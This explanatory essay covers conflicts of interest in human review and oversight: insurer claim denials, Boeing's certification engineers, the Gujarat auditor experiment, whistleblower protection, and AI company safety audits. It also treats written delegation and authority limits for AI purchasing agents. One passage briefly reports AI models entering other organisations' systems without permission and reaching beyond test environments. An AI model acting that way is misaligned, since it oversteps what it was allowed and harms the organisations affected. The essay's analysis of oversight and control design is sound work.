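In many US states, a health insurer may refuse to pay on medical grounds only after one of its own doctors has reviewed the claim. The doctor is supposed to protect the patient from an unfair refusal, but works for the company that keeps the money when a claim is refused. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to compare each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. When the two didn't match, the program sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. According to former employees, the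 doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that fifty denials took ten seconds.

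The company wanted speed because it saved money. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small bill than to contest it. PXDX removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A company document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, the insurer would pay an average of only $17.50 per denied $350 claim, plus the cost of handling the appeals.

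Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Cigna also timed other work. A follow-up article by ProPublica, republished by the physicians' organisation PNHP, lists target times from early 2022, including four minutes for a prior authorisation (approval needed before treatment) and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Day, a Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues writing that nobody could do these cases well in four minutes. Cigna reportedly threatened to fire Day for working too slowly. In the inequality, *r* was high for a doctor who read the files carefully, and *q* was low because there were few appeals.

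Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, no patient went without care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PXDX, argued that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, some of them for care that was unneeded or even harmful. If the list were always right, having a doctor read the file would only add cost, but the list is based on billing codes alone. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for bone pain that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't establish how often PXDX was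 wrong, but in this one a doctor could have found the mistake in the file, and a second employee of the same company let it stand.

In July 2023, patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in Sacramento, alleging that it failed to examine insurance claims individually, as California law requires (Associated Press, 2023). In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the suit but let other parts go ahead, including the allegation that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not software, make any decision that care is medically unnecessary. But Cigna's medical directors were licensed clinicians, so requiring a clinician's sign-off protects patients only if somebody also checks how the clinicians reach their decisions.

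UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, reportedly put pressure on employees through a numerical target. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. An employee who gave a slow-healing patient three more days would miss the target unless other patients left early. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides staff and that doctors make the coverage decisions.

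A class action filed that month in Minnesota alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for this type of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is what one would expect if staff had been under pressure to shorten stays, though it doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the refusals.

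Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, pays most claims without requiring approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. A licensed clinician must confirm each refusal. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality. If that share were 15%, for example, a company would earn $600 for refusing a $4,000 operation and nothing for approving it. The clinician may earn a fixed salary but works for a company whose income depends on refusals.

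WISeR has safeguards that PXDX lacked. The quality adjustment can reduce the pay of a company that refuses too many requests, and a doctor whose request fails can resubmit it as often as necessary. However, resubmission takes the doctor's and patient's time and is comparatively little burden on the reviewing company. A flat fee per request reviewed would have given the company no stake in the answer, but also no reason to look hard for waste.

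### Engineers who certify aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs and test results against safety rules and sign on its behalf. In the older form of the arrangement, the FAA chose the individual engineers, who answered to FAA specialists for their certification work, though the manufacturer paid them. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer form, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises a unit within the company. Boeing then selected the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and some 45 FAA employees oversaw them.

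Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In September 2020, the US House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

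In another case, Boeing discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. One of the authorised engineers agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. These engineers had expertise and access that an outsider would have lacked, but they did not tell the FAA, which learned of the fault only after the first crash.

Fear of the employer may explain part of this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A survey can't show what any one engineer was thinking in 2012, and some may have believed that the problem was under control. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so returning the work to the agency would not have solved everything.

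In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of such a unit and barred manufacturers from interfering with members' work for the regulator. Boeing changed whom its unit's engineers reported to for certification work, so that their ordinary managers had less power over them. An expert panel required by Congress reviewed the change in February 2024. It found fewer opportunities for retaliation than before, but some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and in the ranking that determines whom the company lays off first.

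The FAA has since restored some of Boeing's authority. It had stopped Boeing's employees from issuing airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years. From the end of September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft of both types again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. This allows a continuing comparison of the company's judgement with the regulator's, which the old arrangement never did. If Boeing's inspectors pass aircraft that the FAA's would have failed, the difference should show up in the records. The comparison covers only whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design, and the fault in MCAS was in the design.

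### What changed when somebody else paid the auditors

The strongest evidence that rules about pay and appointment can make reviewers more honest comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Because the plants chose and paid the auditors, an auditor who reported excessive pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to the new system.

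For those plants, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, so neither side could choose the other, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audit, technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke). Repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Reported values clustered just below the limit, as they would if auditors picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not depend on finding more honest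 people.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the range to a point where 58 out of 100 plants under the old system polluted more. This is modest next to the change in the reports, but it means that honest reports changed what the plants did. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

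In the terms used for the reviewer at his desk, random assignment and central pay lowered *r*, because an honest auditor no longer lost business, and the repeat measurements raised *q*. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell from the trial how much each contributed. A company that adopts central pay without the repeat measurements can't assume it will get most of the benefit.

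The rechecks also relied on a technician being able to put a probe in a chimney and get the right answer the same week. Overseers of AI often have no such quick check. When a reviewer approves an AI agent's action or declares a new model safe to release, people may not learn whether the reviewer was right until years later, if ever. Companies can partly make up for this by planting harmless test cases whose correct answers they know.

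### When acting on a warning exposes the person who gave it

The auditors in Gujarat visited many plants and could risk displeasing one, but an employee who reports a colleague or a boss has to go on working with them. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) ask how anyone can rely on reports from a person whom the accused can punish. The usual remedy is to promise anonymity, but they cite experiments in which people were no more willing to use anonymous hotlines than other channels. They suspect that anonymity offers little protection when only a few people could have known about the wrongdoing. For example, if two police officers share a patrol car and one is reported, he knows his partner reported him.

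The model has three people, who could be a manager, an engineer and the head of a board committee at a technology company. The manager decides whether to hide a danger. The engineer sees what the manager does and tells the committee head either that things are fine or that they aren't. The committee head can't verify the message, and has announced beforehand how likely an investigation is after each one. The manager never sees the message but does notice any investigation, and can threaten to punish the engineer if one takes place.

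The natural policy of investigating whenever the engineer raises the alarm, and only then, fails completely because an investigation would prove that the engineer had talked. The manager threatens something dreadful if one ever happens, so the engineer keeps quiet. No investigation follows, and the manager loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to be carried out.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's remedy is to sometimes investigate even when the engineer has reported that all is well. In an invented example, the manager gains 30 by hiding the danger and loses 40 if an investigation exposes it. The engineer values having reported truthfully at 10 if an investigation follows. The manager loses 2 for each unit of suffering he inflicts on her, since retaliation takes effort and could get him into trouble.

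| Chance of investigation after an alarm | Chance after "all is well" | Threat needed to silence the engineer | Manager's expected cost of hiding the danger and silencing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | just over 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | just over 20 | about 32 |
| 100% | 50% | just over 20 | about 40 |

With the first policy, the manager hides the danger and keeps the whole 30. With the second, raising the alarm only doubles the chance of an investigation, from 40% to 80%. The engineer could suffer retaliation even if she said nothing, so the threat has to be twice as large to keep her quiet. The manager would also have to carry it out whenever an investigation happened by chance. In 40% of cases he would lose 40 to the investigation and 40 to the retaliation, or 32 on average, which is more than the 30 he gains. If he left the engineer alone, she would report him and he would face an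 investigation 80% of the time, again losing 32 on average. He does better by not hiding the danger. The engineer's freedom to speak is necessary to deter him, because random investigations at 40% without any reports would take only 16 from him on average.

The remedy requires the committee to investigate two honest teams out of five under the second policy and half of them under the third. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that the committee can investigate fewer honest teams if it also ignores some alarms, because how much an investigation reveals about whether there was an alarm depends only on the ratio between the chances of investigating with and without one. Ignoring one alarm in five, as the second policy does, would be hard to defend when lives are at risk, and the third policy avoids this by conducting more investigations. A company could also fix the danger quietly at once and decide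 at random whether to investigate who hid it.

The model also explains why an absence of complaints is poor evidence of safety. It may mean that nothing is wrong, or that the threats are working. In the working-paper version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) give the example of eBay, where sellers could retaliate against buyers who left bad reviews and 99.1% of feedback was positive. To tell the two explanations apart, they propose changing both investigation rates while keeping their ratio fixed, for instance from 20% and 10% to 80% and 40%. Because the engineers' reports depend on the ratio, they would stay the same if people's conduct did. A fall in reports therefore indicates that managers are behaving better, not that engineers have become more frightened.

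This assumes that the committee keeps to its announced chances and that managers believe it will. The full model also allows for malicious reporters, who want an honest colleague investigated, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that protecting informants protects malicious ones too. Their result is a theorem about what people would do if they calculated correctly. It is not backed by a trial like the one in Gujarat, although the Boeing engineers who feared what would happen if they reported pressure fit the pattern.

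### What company staff do better than outsiders

These failures don't show that outsiders should do all the reviewing. After the second 737 MAX crash, the acting head of the FAA told the US Senate that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion more a year to take over the work it delegated. Even with the money, it would have had to hire many of those people from the manufacturers, because few others know how to certify an airliner.

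Company staff also see things that nobody would think to show an outsider. Boeing ran the 2012 simulator test in its own building, years before the aircraft carried passengers, and an FAA engineer could have learned about it only if somebody at Boeing had mentioned it. At an AI company, staff can read a model's internal records, repeat a strange result the same afternoon, and hear colleagues' doubts in casual conversation.

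Speed matters most when an action can't be undone. The outside doctor who overturned van Terheyden's denial was right, but the decision came seven months after the blood test. That delay is tolerable for a disputed bill, but when an AI agent has started to copy a customer database, somebody on duty with access to the system needs to stop it within minutes.

The employer's interest can sometimes also support good oversight. In Will's comparison of insiders and consultants, a firm should use its own people when they gain from the truth. This favours relying on company staff to catch threats that hurt the company too. An AI supplier loses customers if thieves hijack its payment agent, so its reviewers have a strong reason to catch them. But the supplier may gain, at least for a while, if nobody finds out that the agent often pays invoices twice. The joinery could reasonably rely on the supplier's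 staff to stop thieves, but would do well to have its own bookkeeper look for double payments.

### Safety teams and auditors at AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have a very large stake in whether a model is judged safe enough to release. Their safety staff make that judgment partly on behalf of the public, which has no say in hiring them. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that sets out how this should work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who does the same, and an independent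 board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. The White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

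Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor who starts work on 31 December will have no agreed minimum standards to check against for another month. A company might well ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, cites this kind of self-assessment as a conflict that should make readers doubt a favourable report. Desai mainly complains that the accord doesn't settle who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to deal with conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can see the gap in the accord's four layers.

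Each AI company now hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, when auditors left most violations out of their reports. The comparison isn't exact, because auditors of AI companies have reputations to lose and will work under far more public attention than a technician at a dye factory. But they will also have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt more.

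Under the remedy from Gujarat, the companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else would assign the auditors. That could be the government or a body that the six companies set up under public rules. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified people, though, which may be small. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither skill qualifies a person for the whole job. With four qualified firms and six companies, each firm would soon be auditing the same companies again. A fixed fee from the common fund would still help, because an unfavourable report would no longer endanger the auditor's income.

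Somebody would also have to check the auditors. A second firm could repeat a random part of each audit without knowing the first result, as the technicians did in Gujarat. Desai asks for independent quality review and mentions a new service for AI agents that repeats technical tests every quarter, from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC. Repeated tests catch a system that has changed since the last audit, but they do less to catch a deliberately lenient auditor unless someone other than that auditor runs them.

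The accord improves on Boeing's old arrangement by giving internal teams a line to the board that bypasses the managers who want to release the product. Boeing's experience suggests that this won't be enough if those managers still influence salaries and redundancies. The board committee could set the safety team's pay and require its own consent for any dismissal from the team. Bonuses tied to release dates would undermine the team's independence, and so would large holdings of company shares, which rise in value with a successful release whoever the employee reports to. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove that stake, but some would see it as a pay cut and move to another team.

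Directors who are independent of the managers still serve the company. A committee of such directors should be good at preventing disasters that would ruin the shareholders, but less reliable when the harm would fall on other people and the company could survive it. Only someone outside the company can be expected to press concerns about that kind of harm, which is an argument for letting the auditor also report serious findings to the government. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves.

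Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Each company found these problems itself and disclosed them without waiting for an auditor. Outsiders can't tell how many other findings went unpublished, and the absence of complaints in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model presents the same difficulty.

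Their result applies to the board committee. If it looks into a team only after a warning, the team's manager can infer from any inquiry that one of perhaps six people has spoken. Each quarter, the committee could also pick some teams at random and examine them as thoroughly as the teams it had been warned about, without telling anyone which were which. To reach the two-to-one ratio in the example, it would have to examine half of the teams it had heard nothing about, and it would probably settle for fewer. Even a smaller share would give an engineer some protection, and the examinations might find problems that no employee had noticed.

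The joinery's owner can't set up any of this at her supplier. She can ask whether its reviewers earn more for approving quickly, who decides their promotions, and whether an outside firm rechecks a sample of their decisions. The supplier may decline to answer, or give answers she can't verify. She can still decide which payments its staff may approve, and leave approval of the 9,400-euro timber payment to the bookkeeper.

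## Granting authority and settling who is responsible

The joinery's owner has chosen her bookkeeper to approve what her AI agent buys. If she only tells him informally, nobody knows how much he may approve, what happens when he is ill, or who is responsible for a mistake. A written delegation settles these points before the first doubtful order arrives, and software can enforce most of them.

### A written delegation for a purchasing agent

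Suppose the agent orders timber, hinges and glue, and pays for them. With invented names, the owner might write:

> 1. Tom Keller, our bookkeeper, may approve or refuse orders and payments that the purchasing agent proposes. He may not change the agent's settings or his own limits.
> 2. The agent may spend up to 500 euros per order and 1,000 euros a week without asking. Keller may approve up to 10,000 euros per order and 25,000 euros a month. I decide on anything larger.
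> 3. A new supplier or a changed bank account needs Keller's approval, whatever the amount. He first rings the supplier on the number in our files.
> 4. Keller approves with his own security key.
> 5. Each approval covers only the supplier, account number, goods and amount on his screen. It lapses after 24 hours.
> 6. If Keller has not answered after four hours, the request goes to me. If I have not answered by the end of the next working day, it lapses unapproved.
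> 7. Keller may not pass this authority on. When he is on leave, Eva Roth, our accountant, may approve up to 3,000 euros per order, which counts towards his monthly total.
> 8. The software records every request, what the screen showed, who answered, when and why.
> 9. This delegation ends on 31 March 2027, or earlier if I withdraw it. Withdrawal also stops payments that Keller has approved but the bank has not yet sent.

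The first clause names a person, so nobody in the office can leave the checking to somebody else. It also bars Keller from raising his own limits, since limits he could raise would not protect the owner against him.

The second clause sets the scope. A per-order limit alone would let through all twenty of the earlier fraudster's 470-euro invoices. With the weekly total, the agent could pay two of them, but the third would bring the week's spending to 1,410 euros, so it would go to Keller. The monthly total limits what Keller himself could steal before the owner reads her bank statement, though he could use up two months' allowance within days around the turn of the month.

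*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for a set of actions authorised in advance. In its example, an agent rebooks a business trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin, and costs at most 200 more than the old one. Otherwise a person decides. Even when acting alone, the agent only holds the fare and drafts a message, and does not buy the ticket. The joinery's agent could likewise reserve timber while a request waits for Keller, if the supplier charges nothing for cancelling.

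Clause 4 requires a security key, a small device that Keller has to touch, because an emailed approval could come from anyone who can get into his mailbox or imitate him. The key also guards against the agent clicking "approve" itself if it can operate his computer. Such checks are often missing. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, cite a measurement of 7,973 servers that offer tools to AI agents over the internet. About two in five let anyone use the tools without identifying themselves.

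Even a genuine approval can end up authorising something else. Wei and Xiong describe how an instruction to send a certain summary to Alice turns into a permission to send mail, and then into a check that the login is valid. The login passes the check, but nothing stops the summary from going to Bob. Similarly, "pay this supplier 9,400 euros into this account" could shrink to "Keller approved a payment". Clause 5 prevents this by tying the approval to the details he saw. Since 2019, European banks have likewise had to tie the code that confirms an online payment to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. Tying the approval to the details doesn't help if they were already false when he approved them, so clause 3 has Keller ring the supplier.

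The rule for unanswered requests costs the joinery money. Suppose a late delivery costs 60 euros, and one unanswered request in 200 is a fraud for 9,400 euros. Paying automatically would then lose 47 euros per request on average, which is less than the cost of waiting, so on those figures silence should count as approval. But fraudsters would soon learn to send their requests during Keller's holidays, and waiting becomes cheaper once more than about one unanswered request in 157 is a fraud.

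Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes software that would enforce most of these clauses. The owner signs a machine-readable mandate that sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those a person must confirm, and those that are forbidden. The software refuses anything the mandate doesn't mention. It shows the overseer each request next to the clause that triggered it, and keeps a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. If the owner later decides that a refused order was fine, she adds an entry instead of editing the old one. *Mandato* is an unfinished design with no results yet. Racioppi notes that it limits authority without supplying judgment, so an order for 9,000 euros' worth of the wrong oak could satisfy every clause.

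Withdrawal takes effect at once only if the software checks Keller's authority at the moment of payment. If it checks only when he logs in, he can keep approving payments until the evening. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorising AI agents, therefore checks every link in a chain of delegation each time rather than relying on an earlier result. These checks require a connection, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that withdrawal may reach a disconnected task late. It recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk actions and a stated maximum delay. In Racioppi's design, the software stops permitting actions when its list of withdrawals is too old. With a limit of ten minutes, a dismissed overseer could still do damage for about ten minutes.

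*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) advises government departments to rehearse withdrawing their agents' authority and measure how long the agents keep acting afterwards, since those actions may still bind the department. The joinery can do this in a few minutes with a one-euro test payment.

### Why authority should only shrink

Clause 7 lets the accountant approve less than Keller, but not more. If a delegate could pass on more authority than he had received, he could get around his own limit. Keller, for example, could give his nephew authority over 100,000 euros and have him approve what Keller himself may not.

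Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, put the principle into mathematical form for chains of AI agents. Each agent has a set of permitted tools *T*, a budget *B*, a marker *h* that is 1 if a human must approve and 0 if not, and a set of records *E* that it must keep. When two sets of rules apply to the same task, the software combines them:

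*T* = *T*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>2</sub>, *B* = min(*B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>), *h* = *h*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *h*<sub>2</sub>, *E* = *E*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>2</sub>

The combined rules allow only the tools that both sets allow, use the smaller budget, and require every approval and record that either set requires. Suppose the purchasing agent may order timber and hinges for up to 10,000 euros with Keller's approval. It passes the task to another agent, whose settings allow hinges and glue for up to 50,000 euros without approval. The second agent may then order only hinges, for up to 10,000 euros, with Keller's approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining rules this way can never add a tool, raise a budget or remove a required approval. An agent therefore can't avoid Keller's approval by passing the order to an agent with looser rules. They also prove that the combined rules are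 no stricter than needed to satisfy both sets.

A delegate who divides his authority among several people can hand out more than he has, even if each share is smaller than his own. If Keller, who has 25,000 euros, could give three assistants 10,000 each, together they could spend 30,000. Wei and Xiong give the simplest case, in which two agents that may each make one purchase will make two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the shares add up to no more than the delegate has left. Two agents might also check a remaining budget of 10,000 euros in the same second and each spend 8,000, so the software has to reserve the money for one agent before the other can check.

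Armesto and Kolb add that an organisation may allow two steps separately but forbid one person from taking both, such as drafting a payment and approving it. The owner's delegation doesn't stop Keller from telling the agent to order something and then approving the order himself, so she should add a clause that sends such orders to her. She could also require two signatures for the largest purchases, an arrangement that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists among the basic types of delegation.

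Anthropic applies a similar limit to its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that the company wants its training to produce. Operators build products with Claude, and users talk to it through those products. Under the current version, from January 2026, an operator can let users change Claude's behaviour only as far as the operator itself could, and the operator has to stay within Anthropic's policies.

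The same roles apply when one Claude directs others. The directing model acts as their operator or user and should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. If one of them reports that Keller has approved an order, the directing model has learned only that an approval may exist, and the payment software still requires the approval itself.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be warier of unverified messages that loosen its limits than of those that tighten them. The owner can do this in her firm by letting any employee stop a payment by phone but requiring her own signature to raise a limit. A prankster could then hold up her deliveries, though. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, so the joinery still needs software that enforces the limits whatever the model does.

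In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, software that followed their rules intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, while the agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. The proofs hold only if the software's information is correct. If it misidentifies a new supplier as an old one, it will apply the wrong rule even though the mathematics is sound. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the narrowing of authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a consensus. It also describes how agents summarise or drop parts of a task as they pass it on. Authority should shrink along a chain, but each overseer needs as much information as the one before. An accountant who sees "order 118, 2,900 euros" without Keller's note that the supplier sounded odd on the phone is less able than Keller to spot a problem.

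Sometimes a stand-in needs more authority. If a 5,000-euro order arrives during Keller's holiday, Roth can't approve it and Keller can't authorise her to. Roth has to ask the owner, who can grant that authority.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Keller has the right to refuse a payment of 9,400 euros, but that doesn't mean he controls what the joinery pays. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects, at least one of which would be disastrous. Either can make an effort to find out which projects are good. A boss who hasn't found out would be foolish to choose at random. If the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things, the boss does best to approve whatever the subordinate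 proposes, and so has formal authority but not real authority.

Keller is in the boss's position towards the purchasing agent. Suppose he investigates 30 of every 100 orders himself and relies on the agent's summary for the other 70. His title and security key cover all 100, but he controls only 30. He isn't necessarily lazy if he approves the rest, because most of the agent's orders are good and refusing them blindly would halt the workshop. The owner can give him real authority over more orders only by making it easier for him to find things out for himself, not by widening his formal powers.

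Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates of an ill-informed boss try harder because they expect to get their way. This applies to Keller, the bookkeeper, in his dealings with the owner, but hardly to an AI agent, which needs no such encouragement. Suppose the decision he prefers is worth 100 to him, the one she prefers is worth 60 to him, and she forms her own view half the time. If she has the last word, investigating an order gains him only 50 on average, because his findings don't count when she has a view. If he has the last word, investigating gains him 70, because he gets 100 if he investigates and an average of 30 if he doesn't and follows her advice when she has any. If she often overrules him, he may stop investigating. But if she gives him the last word, she accepts that he will sometimes choose what he prefers instead of what she does.

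An employer who punishes refusals also leaves an overseer with formal authority only, however well informed he is.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that make high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who gets credit, so both articles would cover a program that ranked applicants for an apprenticeship. They would not cover the joinery's purchasing agent, because ordering timber is not a high-risk use.

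Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 26(2) gives an overseer most of what effective oversight requires, but doesn't mention the overseer's intentions. An organisation could appoint a well-trained person with full authority to refuse, then pay that person a bonus for every approval.

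The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of suspects. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. Since these authorities are among the most likely users, the exception could apply to much of the technology's use.

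Data protection laws have to define human involvement because they restrict fully automated decisions about people, and organisations could easily escape the restrictions if a person's signature were enough. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. According to guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision stops being solely automated only if a human with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data.

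In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court found that the agency had real authority, although the bank had the formal right to decide.

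Under British law, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. In judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. California's rules are more specific. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must comply from 1 January 2027. For a human's involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, would not have had time for such an analysis.

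These laws mostly concern the overseer and the decision, and American trust law offers more guidance on appointing somebody. Trustees, who manage money for other people, traditionally had to make investment decisions themselves, even if they knew little about investing. Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most US states have adopted, lets them delegate these decisions if they take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions, and the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. The drafters comment that a trustee could not prudently accept a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement.

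Section 9 doesn't apply to a joinery, but it is a good standard for the owner to follow. She would fall short of it if she picked Keller because he sat nearest, told him to "keep an eye on things" and never looked at his approvals. If she considers the AI supplier's reviewers instead, she should check whether their contract excludes liability for reckless approvals.

### Who takes the blame

An organisation can't expect to shift the blame to its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That still leaves open which people should answer for a harm.

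Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person can be a designer or a manager, not only the one who clicks "approve".

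Suppose the joinery's software shows Keller only the line "weekly supplier payments", and a payment to a fraudster's account goes through. The software's designer knows that the screen leaves out account numbers, but not that the joinery's owner relies on it to catch fraud. The owner doesn't know what the screen leaves out. Keller, who has the title of overseer, knows less than either of them. If none of the three could have put these facts together, the tracing condition fails.

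However, "in a position to understand" can be read loosely. A company could send Keller on a half-day course and then argue that he might have worked out what the screen was missing. The condition means little unless the overseer had a realistic chance to understand the system in the time and with the information available at work.

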